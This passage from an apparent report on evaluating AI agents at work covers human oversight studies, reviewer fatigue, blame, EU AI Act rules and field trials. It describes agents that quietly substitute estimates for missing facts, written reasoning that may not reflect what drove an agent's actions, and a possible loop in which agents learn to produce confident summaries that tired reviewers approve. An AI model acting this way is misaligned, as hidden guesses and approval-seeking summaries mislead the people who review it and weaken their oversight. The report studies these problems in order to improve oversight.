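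The first study used Magentic-UI's existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

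For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the list. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

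The third study tested a new display built around the list. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The 95% interval for this effect includes zero, so the new display may not be faster. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the new display (from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48).

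Based on the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came entirely from fewer false alarms, because participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

With the new display, users' confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The interval for this increase only just excludes zero, but the result is worrying because overconfident users have less reason to look again. The display showed a green tick when the agent's trace stated that it had met a requirement, even if the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

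The displays might differ more in everyday use than they did in the study, because participants could use the browser freely and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in ordinary life. The purchasing company should still be cautious about a screen that puts a tick beside "quantity matches request", because its clerk might work faster and feel more confident while letting just as many wrong orders through.

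### When the standard of correctness changes

Measuring a hit rate requires deciding which results are wrong, but users can change their minds about what they want. In the first Microsoft study, one participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably enough. Others added items to a food order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they had the result.

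People can also disagree from the start about what counts as a correct answer. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and three participants noticed this. One wanted to use the average price in the calculation, another the highest price, and the third the weekend price. A benchmark with a single correct answer would count at least two of them as wrong.

This also affects the clerk's score. Suppose the purchasing manager reviews the 20 wrong orders and would accept four of them, such as a box of 12 filters when the workshop had asked for ten. If the clerk let those four through and caught 12 of the other 16, the hit rate would be 12 out of 20 (60%) by the original requests but 12 out of 16 (75%) by the manager's later judgement.

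The manager might accept the larger box for a good reason, such as learning that the supplier sells filters only in twelves, or just to avoid the trouble of sending the order back. A tester could ask for the requirements in writing before anyone sees the order, then record each change and the reason for it. The tester could report both hit rates and show how much of the difference came from changed standards.

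Reviewers also need the option to answer that they cannot tell. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues planned to classify each answer in their second study as correct or incorrect, but realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid judgement for several tasks. They expect human review to remain important even as agents improve, partly because users' standards are personal and can change during a task.

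### Experts, real stakes and long use

Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that research on human oversight consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. The coding experiment and the Microsoft studies fit this description fairly well. They tested people working alone in single sessions, and the researchers chose most of the tasks.

An expert team could do better. Its members know their own software, usually have more tests and can review each other's work. The advanced programmers in the coding experiment also did better. But real projects are larger, and a defect in thousands of lines of code may be harder to find than one in a single short function.

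Real consequences could also change the results. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious. The purchasing company's clerk might read a $5,000 order more closely for the same reason, but might also have 49 other orders to review that day.

A model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as an aid to overseers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it may not reflect what drove an agent's actions.

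Studies of a single session also cannot show what happens over months of use, when reviewers may tire or lose skill. The coding experiment included a silent defect in every third task, whereas the purchasing agent's clerk would see an average of 49 correct orders for each wrong one. If a single success really is enough to make people less careful, the clerk would be less careful during nearly every review.

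## Whether oversight lasts, and who answers when it fails

A clerk who catches most of the purchasing agent's errors in January may catch fewer by June. After months of reading orders that are nearly all correct, the clerk may be tired, or may have forgotten how to choose a supplier without the agent's help. Psychologists and engineers studied both problems long before AI agents existed.

### The irony of automation

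*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looks at industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where a machine did the routine work and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. The irony is that automation takes away the practice an operator needs to take over well. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The takeover will also probably come when the process is behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual.

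Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in without warning does not have this picture.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

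Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The first supervisors of automated plants could also rely on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would lack. The purchasing company could face the same problem, because its present clerk may have spent years choosing suppliers, but a clerk hired next year might never do so.

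Some of these findings apply to agents better than others. A clerk checking a purchase order has time to look something up, unlike an operator facing a failing reactor. Reading 50 orders is also more varied than watching a still dial, so the half-hour limit may not hold. The loss of knowledge seems more likely to carry over, since it depends only on how seldom people do the work themselves.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

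Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony does apply to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users approve requests out of habit, and they also get less practice at the underlying task, which makes them worse at recognising mistakes.

Training could make the problem worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by signals such as user approval. Suppose a tired clerk approves 99% of orders that come with a short, confident summary, but only 95% of the same orders when the summary lists the agent's doubts. Training on those approvals would favour confident summaries, which would give the clerk even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not report observing it in an agent.

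Their direct evidence on agents consists mainly of developer interviews and users' own accounts of supervising coding agents. One user called the work "stultifying". These accounts show that people find the work dull and hard to follow, but do not measure how many more errors people miss after six months of it.

Much of the other evidence comes from different settings. Research on aviation and industrial control supports the claim that passive operators lose track of what a system is doing. A study of clinicians who received repeated software alerts suggests that evaluators could track fatigue by recording how often people accept a system's recommendations. Studies of chatbots found that users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy and preferred models that flattered them.

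Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak evidence that they lost skill, because a writer's brain may have less to do while software helps. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that overseeing agents weakens people's skills, but gives little idea of how much or how quickly.

### Three objections

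One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These points show that adapting will be harder than it was with search engines, but not that people will fail. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often than beginners, which could be a sign of adaptation.

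Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of their proposals are changes meant to improve the interface. But a better interface does not shorten a reviewer's working hours, a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. The Microsoft experiment with green ticks beside the agent's claims gives some support to the last point, since users who missed errors became more confident.

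The most far-reaching objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also expect some failures from any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. If training relies on the approval of tired reviewers, it may reward agents for being easy to approve. Their reply is convincing for current agents. With much better agents, the difficulty Bainbridge described would remain as long as a person had to catch their rare errors.

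Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. The purchasing software could prompt the clerk to write down the expected quantity before showing the agent's order, so the agent's figure does not influence the clerk's. The company could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly place orders without AI. It could also ensure that the reviewer does not benefit when an order goes through.

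Regular unaided work resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. The two papers differ more on planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues would use to detect failing attention and prompt a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate. The company could reduce this risk by telling the clerk afterwards which errors it had planted.

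### How much one person can review

Suppose the company grows until its agent places 500 orders a day, ten of them wrong. A clerk who spent eight hours a day reviewing them would have less than a minute for each order. Suppose also that the clerk catches 90% of the errors when shown 50 orders, but only 40% when shown 500. A clerk who reviewed every order would then catch four of the ten errors.

The company could instead have software select the 50 riskiest orders. If these contain 80% of the errors, the clerk will catch 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all errors. On an average day, about three wrong orders would get through instead of six, even though nobody would check the other 450.

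Whether selective review catches more errors depends on how well the software ranks the orders. The chosen orders must contain more than 44% of the errors, because 0.9 × 0.44 is about 0.4. If the software chose 50 orders at random, they would contain about 10% of the errors, and the clerk would catch about 9% of all errors.

The cost of the errors could also reverse the result. Suppose the eight errors among the selected orders cost $100 each, while the two among the remaining orders cost $5,000 each. Selective review would then prevent an average of $720 in losses a day, while reviewing everything would prevent $4,320 despite catching fewer errors.

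A real evaluation would need measurements in place of these invented figures. The company would have to measure the clerk's hit rate and false-alarm rate at several workloads, perhaps 50, 100, 200 and 500 orders a day. To find what share of all errors fall among the riskiest orders, someone would also have to check a sample of the supposedly safe ones carefully. The company would also need to know what the errors in each group cost.

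The evaluation should repeat the measurements late in the day and after several months. With the same ranking, selective review would stay above the original 40% until the clerk's hit rate on the 50 orders fell below 50%. If the rate recovered after a week's holiday, fatigue would be the likely cause. If it stayed low and the clerk had also become worse at placing orders unaided, a loss of skill would be more likely.

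Records of the clerk's behavior could give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A faster clerk may simply be more efficient, so the company would still need planted errors to distinguish efficiency from inattention. This monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If managers judged clerks by minutes per order, some might leave orders open on the screen without reading them.

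### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Drawing on their fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh identify four components of effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its work, including the intermediate steps. Control means being able to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools. Intervention means stopping or correcting it in time.

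Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed focused on intervention, and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done.

One laboratory task shows how much observation can depend on expertise. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving through the air. The lead researcher checked the data with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, something went wrong before the labelling. A second graph showed the leg's speed, with a line marking the threshold above which the leg counted as moving. Shading marked the periods when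 the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless when it is grooming or standing still.

The researcher could check these points quickly without reading the agent's whole log. Someone who did not know how flies walk might learn little from the same graphs. The graphs also would not show the one-frame shift described earlier.

The four components overlap with the conditions that Langer and colleagues reported from the Dagstuhl seminar. Knowledge and observation together resemble epistemic access, while control and intervention resemble causal power. But the laboratory list does not separately include self-control or fitting intentions. Fatigue and pressure to approve would weaken these two conditions, so a clerk who has all four components in the morning could still miss errors by late afternoon.

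The laboratory was an unusual workplace because its staff were testing agents, so they had reason to examine results that an ordinary user might accept. They also ran the agents under set conditions and studied the results afterwards, rather than watching continuously. Passi and Singh describe individual cases and do not count how many errors the team caught, so their fieldwork is better evidence of what oversight requires than of how often it succeeds.

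### The shortcuts developers use

Dhanorkar and colleagues recruited their 17 developers through professional contacts and referrals, and accepted only people who used agents for work at least weekly. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers interviewed them for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asking what they did before, during and after an agent's work, then sorted the answers into themes. Most participants worked for the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part.

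The developers used four shortcuts, or heuristics, when they reviewed finished work:

| Shortcut | Example from the interviews | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a record of what the agent did | A developer read the plan and the result but not the steps in between | The agent departs from its plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | A developer would ignore the code itself if people had fully checked the tests | The tests miss the defect |
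| Skim for signs of trouble | A developer glanced at the outline of each function before submitting the code | The error looks plausible |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A developer released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month | The reviewer cannot recognise the mistake |

Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects, which shows the danger of relying on tests. Trust may be harder to correct on unfamiliar subjects, because extra review time does not help someone who would not recognize a mistake. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but both agents could make the same mistake.

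Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or simply a way of coping, then decided they were imperfect but necessary, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems right, but the interviews cannot show which shortcuts are safe enough, because they include no count of the errors each one let through.

The developers also felt distant from code they had not written. One who wanted to change something as minor as a font size spent a long time working out how the agent's code worked. This resembles the problem Bainbridge described, in which people lack a mental picture of the process. It does not show that the developer had lost any skill, since people also struggle to read their colleagues' code.

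The laboratory fieldwork, the interviews and the argument that oversight weakens the overseer support one another, but they are not independent, because Samir Passi is an author of all three. Studies by other teams that followed the same reviewers for months would be stronger evidence than further interviews.

### Who gets the blame

When oversight fails, the overseer is often the easiest person to identify. If a clerk approves a disastrous order after approving 429 others that day, the record will show the approval and the clerk's name, but it may not show how many orders came before.

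In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed or managed it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident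 had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that leave out the control room's designers, the managers and the regulators. A few famous accidents cannot show how often explanations leave these people out, but they show how an investigation can go wrong when it considers only the last person who touched the controls.

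Legal liability is separate from blame. Contracts and the applicable law determine who must compensate a customer, even when the clerk's name is on the approval record. But the available records can affect both liability and blame, so Passi and Singh want companies to secure access to an agent's logs before they adopt it, and to agree in advance what counts as an incident. They would include cases in which an agent reaches an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method. They also want companies to specify who may stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand that it repeat the work.

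### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems for effective human oversight, in proportion to each system's risks, autonomy and context (European Commission, *Article 14*). An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that buys filters probably would not.

The system must enable its overseers, as appropriate, to do five things:

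- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

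These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed their start from 2 August 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

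The regulation attributes the postponement to delays to standards, guidance and national authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that a system will be presumed to comply if its provider follows the official standards. The content of those standards will therefore matter a great deal, because Article 14 does not specify how many decisions one person may oversee or how many errors that person must catch.

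The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As Langer and colleagues report, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. A provider could display a warning about the bias on every screen, but an overseer whom the deployer gives 500 cases a day could still have too little time to act on it.

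### Evidence of time, authority and skill

A company can easily produce documents to show that it has appointed a suitable overseer. Evidence from the overseer's actual work would be more convincing:

| The overseer needs | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A schedule that sets aside hours for review | Cases reviewed per hour, and the share of planted errors caught at that pace |
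| Authority | A job description that allows the overseer to stop the system | Past stops, how quickly they took effect, and whether managers reversed or punished them |
| Skill | A training certificate | Results on cases handled without AI, repeated after several months |

A record with no stops may mean that the system worked well or that the overseer was afraid to interrupt it. The company could run a drill in which an overseer has to stop a harmless test case during a busy hour. If nobody warned the managers beforehand, the drill would show whether the stop works technically and how they react.

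A lack of time can also keep people from using the authority they have. A clerk who must clear 500 orders a day may have every right to investigate a suspicious one, but ten minutes spent on it would take the time needed for about ten others. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing output targets that discourage careful review. An evaluator should therefore look at the targets and the backlog as well as the clerk's formal powers.

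The same evidence would help an investigator work out what caused an accident. If other trained clerks catch 90% of similar errors under the same conditions, the one who missed the error may have been careless. If they all catch about 40%, replacing the clerk would change little, and the company would have to reduce the workload or restrict what the agent can do.

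## Evaluating agents in real workplaces

To decide whether to restrict the purchasing agent or change the clerk's workload, the company has to study both of them at work. It could do this in several ways:

| Method | What the company does | Comparison it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pilot | Lets one workshop use the agent for a month | The same workshop earlier, or a similar one without the agent | Whether the agent works in practice, and what goes wrong first |
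| Randomised trial | Has software assign each request at random to the agent or a clerk | The clerk's requests from the same weeks | Whether the agent caused a difference in time or errors |
| Staged roll-out | Gives ten workshops the agent one after another, in random order | The workshops still waiting | The agent's effect on whole workshops |
| Monitored use | Rechecks a random sample of orders every month | Earlier months | Whether performance is changing |
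| Incident records | Asks staff to report every order that caused trouble | The total number of orders | New or rare kinds of failure |

A pilot is the easiest to arrange, but its before-and-after comparison is weak. If the workshop spends less time on orders than it did the month before, the agent may be the reason, or the workshop may have had a quiet month. Pilots are better for finding problems while their consequences are still small. The company could first let the agent draft orders for a clerk to place, then let it place small orders itself, and only later allow orders up to $5,000. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* describes similar stages in other fields. Drugs must pass preclinical tests before patients take them, and engineers test aircraft designs in simulation first. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed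 to models* advises evaluators to access a system the same way its users do. A pilot with the developer's engineers sitting beside the clerk would not show how the clerk manages alone.

Random assignment keeps a quiet month from skewing the comparison, because both groups of requests arrive in the same weeks. But the groups can still affect each other. A clerk who sees the agent find a cheaper supplier may start using that supplier too, and the trial will then understate the agent's contribution. The company could avoid most of this by assigning whole workshops instead of individual requests, but it would then have only ten units to compare, however many orders they placed.

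In a staged roll-out, every workshop eventually gets the agent, which makes the study easier for staff to accept. But the order has to be random, because if the keenest workshops go first, the company can't separate the agent's effect from the effect of their enthusiasm.

Monitoring can detect a change but not easily explain it, because suppliers, staff and requests also change. Which orders people recheck also matters. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that have a language model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, the teams would not know how often the high-confidence answers were wrong.

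Incident records can reveal failures too rare to show up in a trial. If an agent places a disastrous order once in 50,000, a trial with 1,000 orders has only a 2% chance of including one. In medicine, reports to a US vaccine database helped doctors discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and the finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. But people can report only what they notice, so the records will miss silent defects. And if incidents rise from five in June to ten in July, the agent may simply have placed twice as many orders.

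### When the agent changes during the study

If the agent's developer updates the model halfway through a trial, the result may not be accurate for either version. For example, if the old version saves 5 minutes per order and the new one saves 15, the trial will show an average saving of about 10. In a staged roll-out, the workshops that start last would mostly use the new version, so the company could mistake the model's improvement for a difference between workshops.

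The company could refuse updates until the trial ends, but its precise result would apply to an agent it was about to replace. It could instead record which version handled each order and keep assigning requests at random, which gives a fair comparison for each version. If each version's comparison used half the orders, each estimate would be about 1.4 times as uncertain.

Model updates can also make an agent worse. One team told Pan and colleagues that new models can break an agent whose prompts and checks fit the old model, so the team ran old models alongside new ones. An update is therefore a good time to repeat a pilot, even if the new model has higher benchmark scores.

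### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's first randomised trial of AI tools ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers carried out 246 tasks in software projects they knew well (design summarised in Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026, *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*). Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The tools are long out of date, but the mistaken estimates are a good reason not to measure time savings by asking people.

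METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers described more than 800 tasks in advance, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use.

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
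| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

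A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four others of the same length. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure 10%. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would also make AI seem less useful.

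Agents also made time harder to record, because developers worked on something else while they waited. If a developer gives an agent a task, spends 40 minutes on another project and then checks the result for 20 minutes, the task could count as 20 minutes or an hour. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, which wouldn't show up in a measure of time.

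METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

The purchasing company has an advantage over METR because its software can assign requests to groups as they arrive, and staff cannot easily hold any back. Staff could still bypass the trial by phoning a supplier or quietly using another AI tool. The company should count these cases and keep each request in its assigned group. Dropping them would remove the requests for which people most wanted a different method.

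### The full account of costs

Even a perfect measurement of time saved would not show whether the agent was worth having. For that, the company needs to know the

net benefit = time saved − upkeep − review − correction − expected cost of missed errors.

Suppose the agent saves staff 100 hours a month. Someone spends 15 hours maintaining its instructions, permissions and supplier lists. The clerk spends 40 hours reviewing its 1,000 orders, or 2.4 minutes on each, and another 20 hours dealing with orders stopped during review. That leaves a saving of 25 hours. But the clerk, like Reviewer A in the earlier example, misses eight of the 20 wrong orders. If each takes four hours to put right, that adds 32 hours of work, and the company spends seven more hours a month than it would without the agent.

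The missed errors turn the gain into a loss, but the company could change the result most by changing how it reviews:

| Hours per month | Review every order | Review none | Review the 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upkeep | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Review | −40 | 0 | −4 |
| Correction | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Missed errors, at four hours each | −32 (8 errors) | −80 (20 errors) | −32 (8 errors) |
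| **Net benefit** | **−7** | **5** | **29** |

The last column assumes that software can pick 100 orders containing 16 of the 20 errors, that the clerk catches 12 of those 16 errors, and that the software costs nothing to run.

Reviewing every order is worse than reviewing none, because it takes 60 hours, including corrections, to prevent 12 errors that would have wasted 48. It would save time only if each missed error wasted more than five hours, but then the company would lose at least 15 hours a month by using the agent, with or without review. Checking every order is therefore never the best choice with this clerk and this agent. The company should check selectively, check nothing, or do without the agent.

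That conclusion relies on the average number of hours lost per error. As in the earlier comparison of review methods, a few errors that waste far more time could reverse it. Some harms, such as an injury caused by the wrong part, cannot sensibly be measured in hours.

The company would also be unsure of its figures. If it estimated the clerk's hit rate from a single month, the interval of 39% to 78% calculated earlier would mean that reviewing every order could have a result anywhere between a loss of 24 hours and a gain of seven. A 10% error in the estimate of time saved would move the result by ten hours, also enough to change its sign, and METR's intervals were much wider than that.

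Workshop staff save the 100 hours, while the purchasing department does the upkeep, review and correction. In a survey, workshop staff would probably rate the agent favourably, but purchasing staff might not.

A large time saving on a task also need not produce an equally large gain in value because, as Salman and colleagues point out, workers may shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up. If staff used the time they saved to request more quotations than anyone needed, the agent's figures would improve but the company would gain little.

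Evaluations should also measure the resources an agent uses. Salman and colleagues compared two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and the lighter NanoBot, on 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a more closely measured set of 23 tasks, OpenClaw typically took about three times as long and used 19 times as much memory at its peak. NanoBot did at least as well with fewer resources on 18 of the 23, but both agents failed on ten of those 18. A company should therefore compare the resources used per completed task rather than per attempt.

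### What organisations measure

Pan and colleagues studied how organisations evaluate the agents they already use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. Of 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems that were in use or in a pilot. All the questions were optional, so many results are based on fewer answers. The figure cited earlier, that 74% of these systems rely mainly on people for evaluation, comes from answers about 31 of them.

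Most teams had built their agents to increase productivity (80%) or reduce hours of human work (72%), but only 39% had compared the agent with a system that did not use one, such as existing software or people working alone. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. One team's agent had replaced a human resources process that combined staff and software, so there was no single earlier system to compare it with.

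The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed usually measured productivity by comparing the total time a task took with the agent and with the alternative. Some said that agents that took minutes were still ten times faster than people. This measure covers the first term in the company's account but can leave out the last. For example, an agent that prepared requests for insurance approval got feedback only later, through financial losses or delays for patients, so a team could record the time saved that day and not learn about a mistake for weeks.

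Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark. They relied on users' comments, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the product. Many also limited what the agent could do. One agent that investigated software faults could write reports for engineers but not change the software. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such limits make mistakes less harmful, but they also require people to spend more time supervising.

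Pan and colleagues deliberately studied agents that organisations had put into use, and recruited many participants through professional contacts. Their sample therefore probably leaves out most companies that tried an agent and abandoned it. Among respondents who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but this is weak evidence of how often agents are worth adopting. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, and the limits may have eased.

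More recent evidence from scientists suggests that checking uses up some of the time saved. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of 1,819 researchers who used a version of ChatGPT for academics. OpenAI also surveyed 251 scientists, who said that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks about twice as fast. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. The participants had chosen to join the programme, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. The 45% figure also doesn't measure how much time checking took. Some of the other 55% may have had answers that needed no checking, and some may not have checked.

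Scientists may also have more ideas to check than before. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on discussions with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as a new bottleneck. If an agent proposes 100 hypotheses in a day and a laboratory can test two a week, faster proposals will mostly lengthen the queue. A field study that measured only the time until the agent delivered a hypothesis would miss the wait for testing.

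### Whether test scores predict results at work

If the purchasing agent's 98% test score holds in the workplace, 20 in every 1,000 orders will be wrong. The company can check this during a pilot, but its count has to include the errors the clerk catches in review. If it counted only the wrong orders that reached suppliers, it would miss those errors and the test would look too pessimistic.

Live orders have no answer key, so someone must carefully recheck a random sample to estimate the agent's error rate. Estimating a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 orders, or three-quarters of the agent's monthly output, so the company would do this only occasionally.

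If the pilot showed 40 errors instead of 20, the test would have been a poor predictor in this company, but might still predict well elsewhere. Establishing a benchmark's predictive validity requires results from many agents or many workplaces. Such a study has to allow for companies rarely deploying agents that score badly. Suppose ten agents score between 60% and 99%, and companies adopt only the three that score above 97%. Differences between workplaces might then explain most of the differences in the three agents' results, and the benchmark would seem useless even if companies had been right to reject the other seven.

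Results from real-world use can also improve the tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* gives the example of AI-written code that works but is often misunderstood by users. Once monitoring has revealed this, benchmark developers can test whether code is easy to read as well as whether it runs. Similarly, a US database of medical device incidents showed failures linked to patients' race, and those reports informed new guidelines on who should take part in trials before a device goes on sale.

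Tabassi and colleagues add that if benchmark results do not reliably predict behavior in use, nobody has a firm basis for certifying an agent. A certifier could reasonably ask for evidence from a pilot as well as the benchmark score.

### What to log

An auditor who investigates a wrong order needs to know what the workshop asked for, which model and instructions the agent was using, what it was allowed to do, and which tools it called. The log should also include what the clerk saw before approving the order, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the clerk was careless or the screen was misleading.

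Evaluators can easily leave out an agent's software version. Salman and colleagues' records for their main benchmark identified the agents by product name but lacked complete details of the software version and model settings. The researchers could not fully trace each result to its run, and some results differed between their two sets of records.

Wang and colleagues propose a record that links a mistake's origin to how it spread, whether anyone detected it, how they responded and what happened as a result. Agent frameworks often do not record which actions have already taken effect outside the agent's own system, so an agent restarted from a saved state could pay the same invoice twice. Tabassi and colleagues want audit trails to include the alternatives an agent considered and why it rejected them, although an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

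A complete log soon becomes too long to read. If the purchasing agent handles 1,000 orders a month and makes ten tool calls per order, it will produce 10,000 entries, and an auditor who spent five seconds on each would need almost 14 hours. The company could give the auditor one line per order, plus the full trace for a random sample of orders and for every disputed order. That line should come from the ordering system's records, since a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistakes.

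Detailed logs also conflict with privacy. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. A full log would copy much of that data to a second place, where more people might see it. The purchasing agent's log could contain suppliers' private prices, employees' messages and a record of how quickly the clerk worked.

Deleting the log after 30 days would reduce the risk, but a wrong part might not be noticed for months. Replacing employees' names with codes would help too, but an auditor may need to know whether the person who requested an order was authorized to do so. Someone other than the auditor could keep the list of names and reveal one only when an investigation required it. The company would have to decide in advance what would justify revealing a name.

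### Who evaluates and who pays

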